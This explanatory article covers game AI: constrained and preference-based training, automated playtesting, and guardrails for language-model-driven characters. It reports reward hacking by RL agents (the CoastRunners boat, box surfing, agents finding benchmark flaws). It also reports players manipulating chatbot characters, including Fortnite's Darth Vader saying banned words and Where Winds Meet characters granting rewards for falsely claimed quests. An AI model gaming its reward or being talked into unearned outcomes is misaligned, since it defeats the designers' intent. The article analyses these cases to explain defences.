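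Roy and colleagues compared limits with hand-set penalties on a navigation task. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, many of the seven settings worked. With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met the requirements and performed well, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

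They also made the limits easy to write by treating each unwanted behavior as a yes-or-no event, so a designer can set the maximum share of time it may happen. A limit such as "on lava at most 1% of the time" means the same thing in any level, but the effect of a lava penalty of 2 depends on the other rewards.

When the researchers imposed five limits at once, the agent obeyed them all but never learned to reach its goal. It had found a trivial behavior that broke no rules, much like the racing agent that pulled over to let everyone pass. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of attempts. When it fell short, the weight of the main reward increased.

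An impossible requirement can also ruin training. The researchers told one agent never to touch the ground, and the multiplier grew until the agent's performance collapsed. They kept training stable by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to one. The improved method handled four limits in a larger world with buildings and uneven terrain, although training took up to 50 million steps.

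This kind of limit is weaker than the leashes and damage rules that studios place around hand-written characters. An agent that stays off lava 99% of the time still sometimes steps on it. Because the limits apply to averages, an agent can also meet them while behaving very differently from one race to the next. On the narrow circuit in the racing example, the agent could meet the limit of 2 collisions by hanging back in three races and ramming in the fourth. It would then average 4 overtakes per race, more than it could get by mixing clean racing with hanging back. The designer would need another limit, perhaps on collisions in any single race, to rule this out.

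Constrained training removes the guesswork about how large a penalty a behavior needs, but designers still have to define the behavior that the program counts. If a limit covers only collisions that are the agent's fault, the agent can exploit mistakes in the definition of fault, as early versions of GT Sophy did.

Roy and colleagues tested their method in research environments, not in a released game. Interest in the approach now extends beyond games. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites their paper along with work on safety constraints for language models and robots.

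### Learning from a designer's choices

Some qualities, such as a menacing way of moving, are easy to recognize but don't correspond to any single event that a program could limit. *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021) proposes that engineers first train an agent to do its task and then show the designer short clips of it. The designer picks the clips with more of the desired style, and these choices become an additional "style reward".

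Designers must again find the right weight for this reward. If the weight is too high, the agent performs its style and neglects the task, and if it is too low, the agent's behavior doesn't visibly change. Aytemiz and colleagues instead let the designer set a minimum for task performance. For example, the agent might have to finish a level in 30 seconds while otherwise driving as recklessly as possible. A program then adjusts the weight to keep the agent above that minimum. They tried their ideas on a simplified two-dimensional navigation task.

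In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied a fuller version of preference training to *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game released on Xbox in 2020. They borrowed the procedure from chatbots, which first learn to imitate a huge amount of human text and then learn from judgments of their answers. The researchers kept the test small. At the start of a match, players run across an island to one of three jump pads, which launch them into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the pad they chose.

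Training had four stages:

1. The agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play. It saw only the game's images and produced controller inputs. It reached one of the pads in 56% of attempts, while an agent acting at random never did.
2. It trained further on 300 good examples, 100 for each pad, and its success rate rose to 89%. It now used all three pads about equally.
3. The researchers collected attempts by this agent and compared them in pairs. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which attempt in each pair was preferable.
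4. The agent practiced in the game and received its reward from that model.

The reward model gives each attempt a score, *r*. The probability that the judge prefers attempt A to attempt B is

> 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two attempts with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an attempt that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. About 100 comparisons were enough for the model to predict new ones with more than 90% accuracy. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many in less than an hour.

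The method worked well for the left pad. The right pad should have been equally easy, but after a day of practice, agents trained only on these four stages used it only about 40% of the time. The researchers traced the failure to the second stage. Of the attempts that ended at the right pad, only 1% had begun at the starting points on the right. An agent that started there almost never reached the right pad, so it almost never got the reward.

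They fixed this by having the agent imitate the 20% of attempts that the reward model scored highest before the practice stage began. It then learned to use the right pad reliably. Preferences can make an agent repeat something it already does occasionally, but they have little effect on behavior it never shows. A designer who asks for a new style may therefore need to supply demonstrations first.

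The result is weaker evidence that the method works with human judgment, because a program generated all the preferences from a fixed rule: the chosen pad beats another pad, any pad beats none, and faster is better. Real designers disagree with each other and change their minds. They would also use the method for qualities that no such rule can capture, which makes the reward model's accuracy harder to check.

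### Language models that write the reward

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hands part of this work to language models. The researchers gave one model a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races, obeys the standard rules and shows good sportsmanship, and the model wrote ten reward functions in code. After the first round, a filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgments. The system trained an agent on each of the five, and a second model compared the agents using video and driving data. A person then commented on the best one, and the cycle repeated, for four rounds in total.

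The researchers ran the whole process ten times and raced the resulting agents against 19 built-in opponents, starting from last place. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several reward functions, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
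| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several reward functions, with a model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Without human feedback, the system could still produce a fast driver, but most of its agents broke the limits on contact or on leaving the track. The model's comparisons of agents matched those of human experts 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. Yet the quality of the reward functions diverged across the rounds when no human commented on the results. A few remarks from one person, who was also one of the researchers, evidently provided something that the comparisons did not.

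The researchers added the limit on time off the course because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. So even with automated rewards, they had to watch the races and decide what to measure.

Designers also still write penalties by hand. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that drives using camera images and receives a fixed penalty for any contact with another car, plus one that grows with the difference in speed between the two cars. Another penalty stops it from bouncing off barriers to change direction quickly.

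Another line of research avoids retraining. Sony AI describes a method, Residual-MPPI, that adds a planner on top of the finished GT Sophy policy, for example to make it drive more conservatively. It needs as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for an alternative that trains a correction to the policy. If that holds up in ordinary development, designers could try changes far more often than the people interviewed in 2020 could.

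### Letting only part of the agent learn

A studio can also reduce the problem by giving the trained network less to control. GT Sophy steers, accelerates and brakes, but the game's physics determines how the car responds, so the agent's car can't brake harder than a human player's. Its interface to the game also didn't let it change gear or adjust the traction control.

Microsoft's *Forza* racing series has used a different kind of learned driver since 2005, the Drivatar, which imitates how a particular person drives. From *Forza Motorsport 5* (2013) onward, the games collected players' driving over the internet and put their Drivatars into other people's races. This provides varied opponents, but many people drive badly in a racing game, where crashing does them no harm. Later *Forza* games let players limit the Drivatars' aggression, so they could have a cleaner race without anyone retraining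 the drivers.

In *ARC Raiders* (2025), a shooter by the Swedish company Embark Studios, learning controls how enemies move but not what they decide to do. Players search for supplies in a ruined world patrolled by robots called ARC. 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* explains that the robots combine learned movement with behavior trees. The game's design director, Virgil Watkins, told PCGamesN that the studio used reinforcement learning for the movement of its larger, multi-legged drones.

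Movement is a sensible job for a learning agent because success is fairly easy to measure, and writing rules for a heavy machine that has to balance on rubble after losing a leg would be very laborious. *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026), a Game Developers Conference talk by Embark's machine learning research lead, describes how the studio combined animation, reinforcement learning and physics to teach the robots to walk, run and stumble. Designers can still change a robot's decisions by editing its behavior tree, without teaching it to walk again.

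Embark trained its robots to move but also hand-coded part of their movement. ConsolePCGaming's *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid* reports that the developers added a turning force, which they call "magic", to help a wounded robot keep chasing players when ordinary physics would leave it stuck.

The division has limits, because how a robot can move affects where its decisions take it. According to 80 Level, the robots occasionally end up in places the developers didn't anticipate. A behavior tree that only sets the goal of pursuing the player doesn't determine whether the robot will climb through a gap on the way.

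Many players came to believe that the robots in *ARC Raiders* recorded their favorite hiding places and adapted to them, a theory described in Gfinity Esports' *ARC Raiders’ AI Isn’t Tracking Your Playstyle, Despite What Players Think*. Embark, the game's studio, denied this, and the robots do not learn during play or from player data, according to FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders’ robots don’t learn “on player data”*. Instead, the developers watch clips that players post online and decide what to change. ConsolePCGaming's *Embark says ARC Raiders’ robots still aren’t thinking for themselves* reports that the studio adjusted the behavior of the Leaper, a large jumping robot, after a clip showed a streamer escaping from one by ducking into a tunnel.

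This is slower than letting the robots learn from every match, but it lets the studio test each change before players encounter it. It also keeps players from teaching the robots bad habits, whether by accident or for fun.

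## How do studios find exploits before players do?

Embark can change a robot after a player posts a clip of a trick that defeats it, but by then the trick is public. Studios try to find such faults first. Their methods range from a designer trying out a new level to bots that play unattended all night, but some faults get past all of them.

### People, scripts and bots

Designers test first, by playing what they have just built. They quickly notice a dull fight, but they know how the level should work and tend to play it that way. A test team goes through the game feature by feature, tries to break each one, and writes down the steps that cause a fault so that a programmer can reproduce it. Studios also invite outside players, who have the advantage of not knowing what the designers intended.

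Even professional testers tend to stay on the "happy path", the route through a task that the designers expect, according to *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's experiment, experienced testers completed all 20 tasks in two commercial online games but reached only about 27% of the tracked situations in one game and 41% in the other.

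The results of playtesting also go out of date. A popular online game may receive hundreds of code changes a day, and any of them can break something that worked the day before. Reusing a character can have the same effect. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues about a huge boss monster that his studio made playable on a map built for small creatures. The monster couldn't reach players who hid from it, so it stood there. The team had to write extra code to make it back away and lure them out.

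Scripted checks let a studio repeat a test after every change with little effort. A script could drop a crate behind the stable and confirm that the castle guard goes to investigate. If a programmer later breaks the guard's hearing, the check fails that night. But scripts cover only the situations somebody thought of, so they miss cases such as a goat eating a rose and causing the gate guard to leave his post.

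Bots can cover more ground. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, describe AutoPlayers, a system of scripted bots at Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of the *Battlefield* shooters. A tester gives a bot a goal, such as defending a position, and built-in rules handle the walking and shooting. EA also runs automated sessions overnight to see whether a game stays stable. Most of the footage goes unwatched unless somebody suspects a serious error, as Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*

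Large games would be impractical to test by hand alone. *Battlefield V* had 601 features, and Gillberg and colleagues estimated that testing them manually would take about half a million hours, or 300 years for one person.

### Why release still brings surprises

Suppose the guard who carries an essential key sometimes leaves for the jail and never comes back, so the player gets stuck. This fault could be fairly common even if testers play for 20,000 hours and never see it.

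If it strikes at random, *r* times per hour on average, the chance of seeing no case in 20,000 hours is *e*^(−20,000*r*). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

> *e*^(−20,000*r*) = 0.05, so 20,000*r* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

The fault could therefore occur up to 3 times in 20,000 hours of play. If a million players each play for ten hours, they could encounter it up to 1,500 times.

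| Hours of testing without a fault | Highest plausible rate | Cases in 10 million hours of play |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 hours | 1,500 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 166,667 hours | 60 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 3.3 million hours | 3 |

The second row uses the estimate for *Battlefield V*, and the third assumes the studio tests for as long as its customers will play.

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But tests regularly miss rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once every 20,000 hours, a test of that length has a 37% chance of missing it, and players would then encounter it about 500 times. If a game contained a hundred such faults, about 37 of them would probably reach the public.

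The calculation also makes the studio's testing look better than it is, because it assumes that testers play the final version the way customers do. In practice, the game changes throughout testing, and players do things that no tester tried.

The number of chance encounters with an exploit hardly matters, because players search for exploits on purpose and share what they find. If ordinary play reveals a trick once in 5 million hours, the testers have a 0.4% chance of finding it, while players will stumble on it about twice. If one of those players posts a video, everyone else can use the trick the same evening.

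### Reward hacking as a way of testing

A studio would like testers who look for advantages as persistently as players do. Reinforcement learning produces agents that search this way, often when their developers want them to do something else.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. Although the agent was useless as a racer, it would have been an excellent tester because it showed that a player could get a top score without completing the course.

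Three years later, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders started locking the ramps in place, the seekers found a way to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. An agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and it could do this while holding the box it stood on, so the box moved with it. The researchers didn't know their simulator allowed box surfing until the agents did it.

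Searching for exploits is now also useful for checking tests of AI systems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to look for ways to score well without doing the tasks, and found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks.

*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes how EA researchers tested a learning agent on small game levels. The agent earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. The researchers had removed the collision data from one wall, so a character could walk through it. A scripted bot followed its navigation mesh around the wall every time. The learning agent explored the whole level early in training, came across the faulty wall, and ended up walking through it because that was the shortest route.

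A bot that follows a navigation mesh can't find places off the mesh where characters can walk. The learning agents had only the controls a player has. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that the agents are better testers because they don't know how people are meant to play.

A second level contained five places where a character would get stuck. The researchers marked where the agents were when their time ran out, and the marks clustered at all five. The agents ran on a handful of machines and took about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers equated to 3,000 human players.

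These agents had goals to reach, so they gradually settled on the best route and stopped visiting the rest of the level. To make them keep looking, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded curiosity instead. Their map was 500 meters square, with climbable walls, elevators and difficult jumps. The program recorded every place an agent reached that was more than 5 meters from all the places already on record. An agent that came to a place for the *N*th time, counting visits by all the agents, received

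> reward = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500)

Agents earned a reward of almost 0.5 for reaching a new place, 0.25 for a place with 250 visits, and nothing for a place with 500. Each round lasted a minute of game time. New rounds tended to start at the less visited places, so the agents didn't have to repeat the whole trip to the edge of the explored area.

A group of 320 agents took about 24 hours to cover 90% of the map. Agents that pressed buttons at random never got beyond the easy parts. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) later found in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than a single curious agent.

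The curious agents at EA found the faults the researchers had planted, such as a missing piece of the outer wall, and several they hadn't. In one place, agents got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. In another, the walls sloped enough at one corner for an agent to climb up without the elevator. The designers could also mark an area off limits before training and then see the exact path of any agent that entered it.

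### Finding more than one exploit

Exploring a whole map reveals holes in walls, but many exploits are ordinary actions done in an unusually effective way. EA had this problem with the computer-controlled goalie in its ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers spent hours looking for shots that beat him too easily, and had to look again whenever his behavior changed.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained an agent to score against this goalie. The agent used the same buttons and sticks as a player, and the researchers slowed and smoothed its inputs so that it couldn't rely on superhuman reactions. They trained it 20 times from scratch. In nine runs it settled on a quick shot from the left of the goal, and in the other eleven on a backhand from the right. A developer using this method would have to fix both shots before learning whether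 there was a third exploit.

The researchers solved this by no longer rewarding agents for known tricks. After each agent finished training, the program recorded the type and position of its usual shot. Later agents got no reward for scoring with the same type of shot within 2 meters of that position. With this rule, the first ten agents all found shots that scored more than 10% of the time. Later agents rarely found good new shots, and the researchers stopped at 30 agents, after 48 hours on one PC. Six of the shots matched exploits that human testers had already found. EA did not say which six, so that players couldn't use them.

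One agent learned to get the puck into the net without shooting. The researchers had tried to define in advance what a scoring trick looks like, and their program missed this one because it recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot.

The method is much better at finding exploits than at confirming that a fix has worked. Two series of training runs on the same version of the game found somewhat different shots, so a shot may be missing from a new series by chance. Replaying the old agent can't confirm the fix either, because a slight change in the goalie can make the agent fail while a person could still score. A human tester has to imitate the shot to find out whether it still works.

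### Getting trained testers to work in a real game

Experiments like those with the missing wall used purpose-built levels. When Gillberg and colleagues added learning agents to EA's testing of *Battlefield 2042* and the 2023 remake of *Dead Space*, most of their difficulties arose because the games were unfinished.

They used learning agents only for tasks the scripted bots couldn't do. One was flying helicopters. The flight settings kept changing, and early in development even expert players struggled to steer. A scripted bot walked to the helicopter, and a trained network took over once the bot was in the pilot's seat. In *Dead Space*, a network took over in the sections without gravity.

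The team trained many agents at once to collect experience faster. *Battlefield* supports many players, so five servers could hold 250 agents. *Dead Space*, a single-player game, allowed only seven. The team tried running *Battlefield* faster than normal, but the physics failed and parked helicopters fell through the ground. They eventually trained agents in stripped-down copies of the games, with a flat landscape and no scenery.

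Every major change to a game can also make a trained agent obsolete. Somebody then has to retrain it and perhaps adjust its rewards, and the game's developers seldom have the expertise. When an agent gets stuck, it is hard to tell whether the fault is in the game or the agent. Gillberg and colleagues concluded that machine learning can extend scripted bots but shouldn't replace them.

### Testers that can read the quest

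Online role-playing games pose an additional problem because testers have to follow written instructions to reach most of the content. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company NetEase and several universities presented Wuji, an early attempt to automate this kind of work. It combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method that keeps a varied population of agents, and it rewarded the agents for making progress and for reaching new situations. The researchers tried it on two commercial combat games.

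Wang and colleagues, some of whom also work at NetEase, rebuilt Wuji in 2025 to compare it with TITAN, a tester based on a language model. TITAN receives a short description of the situation and about five recommended actions. After 20 actions without progress, it analyzes what has gone wrong and whether the game is at fault. TITAN completed 95% of the 20 tasks and Wuji 82%. In the first game, TITAN found nine known bugs, Wuji five and the human testers two. In the second game, TITAN found six, but the paper's tables give conflicting counts for the others.

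Some of the difference came from variety in play. One item could be used from the inventory or with an on-screen button, and the button froze the game. Wuji had settled on using the inventory, so it never triggered the fault. One task asked for six kills but sometimes counted as complete after five. The human testers could easily miss this because they were trying to finish the task and the game marked it complete.

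TITAN ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the testers of late 2026 are much more capable. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes one built at Riot Games, the studio behind *League of Legends*. Its goal was to "win the game" in a role-playing game that was unpublished, so the models couldn't have read a guide to it. It played for more than 45 minutes without help and finished the main story. With one of the cheaper models, a run cost about 69 cents. The player character was invincible in these runs and won every fight instantly, so the runs tested the quests but not the combat.

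Paying for a language model to replay the same quest after every update would be wasteful, so a second model turns a successful run into a hierarchical task network, a type of written plan that some studios use to control their characters. The plan leaves out the wandering and asking around. One such plan finishes the whole game in 7.6 minutes without using a language model. If it fails after an update, something on its path has probably broken.

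To measure how well the system finds bugs, Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted fault. Some faults made a quest impossible to finish. Others were design flaws, such as an essential item that dropped 0.5% of the time instead of 50%, or a quest log that gave away a twist. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48. Astra filed 67 reports. A judging model with access to the game's code confirmed 66 of them and could not settle the other. The reports included 11 faults that nobody had planted.

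Reports this accurate save developers a lot of time, but the two best models each missed 17 of the 48 faults in a small game. A studio that releases a game because its automated tester has stopped reporting faults is relying on the same kind of clean result as in the 20,000-hour example.

### Who decides what counts as a fault?

Every test needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether a behavior is correct or a fault. Some cases are simple, such as a crash, which is always a fault. TITAN also raises an alarm when a task stalls or when an action that normally takes a second takes more than ten. Its false alarm rate was 30%, even though these are among the easier cases to judge.

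Most faults are departures from what somebody intended, and that intention may not be written down. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, give this as one reason language models have more trouble finding bugs than fixing them. A model that fixes a bug starts from a description of the problem, while a tester has to notice unprompted that something is wrong. Their test agent predicts the result of each action and investigates if something else happens. The best model they tried, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of 124 known bugs in 30 small games. The hardest bugs to find were contradictions between events that each look normal but occur far apart in a session.

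Models that can interpret images provide another kind of oracle, based on what usually looks right. In *VideoGameQA-Bench* (Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues, 2025), the best of 16 models could tell whether a screenshot contained a glitch in about 83% of cases. The best score fell to 45% when the models had to compare two versions of a scene using a list of acceptable changes, such as different weather or clothing. These models are now old, but newer ones face the same difficulty with the second task, because the pictures alone don't show which changes the designers wanted.

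Lu and colleagues ran a small model on 41 hours of unwatched test footage from EA. It reduced more than 4 million frames to about 2,000 suspicious ones, few enough for a person to review, and roughly half of those showed real bugs. Nearly half of the detections were on-screen error messages, which means the game had already detected those problems itself.

The players who climbed walls on mines in *Deus Ex* would have passed most automatic checks:

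| Check | Result for a player who climbs a wall on mines |
|---|---|
| Has the game crashed or frozen? | No fault |
| Do mines stick to walls and support a player's weight, as designed? | No fault |
| Is the player stuck? | No fault |
| Has the player left the permitted area? | Fault |

Only the last check catches the climbers, and only if the wall is at the edge of the level. If the wall surrounds a guarded building in the middle, no check fails. The players have got past the guards by combining two rules that both work as programmed, in a game whose designers wanted players to find their own solutions. A curious agent could have discovered the climb before release, but Harvey Smith's team would still have had to decide whether it was a legitimate solution or a flaw in the level.

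If a bot reports that players can get into the castle, the designers will probably leave the exploit alone if it uses the goat trick, but repair the wall if players are walking through one with no collision data. They have to consider whether the exploit is fun, how much of the game it lets players skip, and whether it spoils the game for other people.

Studios sometimes keep the exploits they find. While checking *Street Fighter II* (1991) for bugs, producer Noritaka Funamizu noticed that a player with very good timing could land extra blows before an opponent recovered. The studio, Capcom, left this in because it seemed too difficult to matter much. Players mastered it, and these "combos" became a basic part of fighting games. A tester that automatically removed every unintended advantage would have removed combos.

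In *NHL 26*, the goalie has to let in some good shots, or nobody would enjoy playing against him. A shot that scores very often may be a fair result of skill or an exploit, and the training program can't distinguish the two. Fuchs and colleagues leave that judgment to the game's experts, who review the shots after training. Once the experts accept a shot as fair, testers can add it to the list of known strategies, and the next agents will get no reward for finding it again.

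## Can characters run by language models be kept within bounds?

Testers can't list everything a player might say to a character the way they can list the shots that beat a hockey goalie. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word messages. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to test. Several studios have nevertheless released characters that players can talk to freely. The characters' lines come from a language model, a program that builds a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

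### From a player's words to an open gate

Suppose the castle's designer wants players to be able to talk their way past the guard at the gate. Epic Games, which makes the online shooter *Fortnite*, gives outside creators tools for building such characters. Its *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes the main parts.

The designer first writes a role description, which Epic calls a personality prompt. For a guard, the designer might write that he is gruff, loyal and bored, and that he answers in ten words or fewer. A second text describes the scene. The game's code can add facts during play, such as the time of day or the player's level. With each request, the model receives all of this along with the recent conversation and the player's new message.

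Designers correct a character's mistakes by adding lines to its prompt. In Epic's example, a restaurant cashier talks about perfecting their craft in the kitchen, so the creator adds that this character only works the register.

The guard can now talk, but he can't open the gate unless the model returns something that ordinary game code can use. Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains how a creator defines a small form with named fields and describes what belongs in each. A field can hold a number, a yes-or-no answer, an option from a list, or a short text. The model fills in the form, and the game passes it to the creator's code. The guard's form could have one yes-or-no field, *convinced*, and the code could open the gate when the answer is yes.

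A studio can put a guardrail at each step:

| Step | Possible guardrail | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The game gathers facts for the model | Leave out anything the character must not reveal | The player can still supply false facts |
| The player's message arrives | A filter on input | Misses wordings that nobody anticipated |
| The model writes a reply | Rules in the role description | The model may not follow them |
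| The reply goes to the player | A filter on output | Misses offensive replies made of ordinary words |
| The model fills in the form | A fixed range for each field | A wrong answer within the range passes |
| Game code acts on the form | A check against the game's own records | Works only for things the game records |

The first guardrail can be very strong. A guard whose model has never received the password to the treasury can't give it away, except by a lucky guess. The rules in the role description are much weaker, because the model receives them in the same request as the player's words and both influence the reply. A rule against discussing the treasury only makes the guard less likely to discuss it, whereas leaving the roof out of a navigation mesh makes it impossible for guards to plan a route over it.

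Researchers have mostly relied on these weaker rules. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 papers on such characters and similar agents. In 37, researchers used the role description to keep the character within bounds, and they built guardrails that ran as separate parts of the system during play in only two. Researchers on one project found that short personality descriptions couldn't cover every scenario and the model filled the gaps with violence nobody had asked for.

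### Darth Vader learns to swear

On May 16, 2025, Epic added Darth Vader to *Fortnite* as a squad member players could talk to. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote his replies, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, and another program spoke them in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's consent. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* reports that Vader could discuss the squad's weapons, the distance to the storm and nearby loot, so the game was evidently supplying those facts to the model.

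Epic said it had built instructions and filters to prevent responses that broke its rules or could harm players. People who looked into the game's files found bans on sexual language, politics and many other subjects. One instruction told Vader never to say or repeat an offensive word, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025).

Vader became available at 7:00 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, a clip was circulating in which a streamer swore at him while asking about his food, and he repeated the swear word to scold her for it. The scolding suited a stern character, but repeating the word broke the instruction. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that another player posted a clip 40 minutes later in which Vader used an anti-gay slur. GamesRadar+ could not tell whether somebody had edited the second clip. Epic largely settled the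 matter by explaining that Vader had been responding to a prompt about carcinogens and that it had corrected the behavior.

Both corrections were hotfixes, small changes that a studio sends to a live game without waiting for a full update. Epic said it sent the fix for swearing within 30 minutes of the incident, and announced it at 11:19. Online games have long used hotfixes to disable an overpowered weapon or change a faulty number. Hotfixes suit characters like Vader because the model runs on remote servers, where a company can change instructions and filters without players having to download anything.

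A hotfix gives the studio little time to check for side effects. When a programmer changes the health level at which a guard flees, anyone can work out which fights will change. But a new sentence in Vader's instructions goes into every request and could alter his answers to questions unrelated to swearing. A hotfix also can't remove clips that people have already copied, and these limits matter more outside games.

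Epic had other guardrails that didn't depend on catching every bad sentence. If a player kept trying to make Vader break the rules, he would eventually leave the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again during that session. This discouraged persistence, much as city maintenance in *Civilization 4* discouraged players from covering the map with cities. Players could report anything Vader said, and those under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to him, according to Disney, which owns *Star Wars*.

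### Rewards for work that nobody did

Vader's mistakes were limited to what he said, but in *Where Winds Meet*, a free role-playing game set in ancient China, players also talked characters into giving them rewards. Everstone Studio, part of the Chinese company NetEase, released the game worldwide in November 2025 with chatbots playing some of its characters.

Such a character might ask the player to find a hidden treasure. According to PCGamesN, a satisfied character becomes friendly and sends occasional gifts. Players found that they could skip the task. Some claimed to have done it, in wording that the chatbot treated as a description of real events. Others gave empty answers until the character thanked them and ended the conversation. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) describes this as bypassing the conditions for completing certain quests.

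Players also invented facts about the story. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reports that one player convinced a martial artist named Zhao Dali that he was going to be a father, then demanded child support. This harmed no one's game. The unearned gifts are also a small fault, but a more serious one because they let players skip content the studio had built.

The evidence is players' screenshots and comments on Reddit, so it shows that the tricks worked for several people but not how often. They probably worked because the chatbot judged from the conversation whether the character was satisfied. A model that receives only text cannot independently verify a player's claim to have found the treasure.

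### Blocking a phrase or checking the facts

One way to repair such a quest is to add the successful wordings to a filter. Another is to let ordinary game code decide whether the quest is complete, and use the model only for the conversation. If the quest is to find a chest, the two repairs work like this:

| What the player does | Model decides, with known tricks blocked | Game code decides |
|---|---|---|
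| Finds the chest and says so clearly | Reward | Reward |
| Finds the chest but describes it badly | Perhaps no reward | Reward |
| Lies, using a known trick | No reward | No reward |
| Lies, using a new trick | Perhaps a reward | No reward |
| Argues that the chest doesn't matter | Perhaps a reward | No reward |

The filter has to succeed against every new wording, while players need only one that works. Suppose a newly invented trick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past both the filter and the model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tricks succeeds is

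> 1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. Players of a popular game make that many attempts quickly, and a player who succeeds can tell everyone else how.

With the second repair, the game stores whether the player has found the chest in a value that only the chest's code can change. The reward depends on this value and not on anything the player types, so none of the 10³⁰ messages can affect the reward. The designer doesn't have to anticipate the tricks. This prevents every failure in which a player talks a character into granting something that the game can check.

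The second repair is easy to get wrong. A creator could add a *quest complete* field to the model's form and write code that gives the reward whenever the model fills in yes, but the model's output would still determine whether the player gets the reward. The code has to look up the chest in the game's own records instead.

The code's condition also has to be right. If it only checks whether the player is carrying a chest, any chest will satisfy it. But the studio can find this kind of bug with ordinary tests because the same input always gives the same result.

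The character may still say the wrong thing. For example, the model could write a warm thank-you speech for a chest that is still buried, and the player would wonder where the gift was. The game can make this less likely by telling the model, with each request, that the player hasn't found the chest yet.

### What the game can't check

Some decisions depend on the conversation itself. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives an example much like the castle gate one. To enter a tournament, a player might have to reach a certain level and convince a character that they are worthy before the city gates open. The game records the player's level, but its only record of worthiness is the model's answer.

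Combining the two conditions limits what a player can gain by tricking the guard. If the required level is 10, a level 3 player can't get in no matter what they say, and a level 10 player who tricks the guard skips only a conversation. So the designer can let the model judge whether a player has persuaded a character wherever a wrong judgment does little damage.

Designers can make a similar compromise with numbers. Suppose a merchant sells a sword for 100 gold and the model can agree to a discount. If the code rejects any price below 80, nobody can talk the merchant into giving the sword away. But players will share whatever argument reliably gets the lowest price, so the designer should assume that players will pay 80.

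A tabletop role-playing game is a harder case because players can attempt almost anything, so programmers can't list the possible actions beforehand. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a language model that runs such games and a second model that judges whether a player's action follows the rules and fits the story. The researchers tested this second model against 11 types of attack. A judging model can handle actions that nobody foresaw, but it has to read the player's account of the action, so players can try to fool it too. Code is safer than a model for judging actions that can be checked against the game's records.

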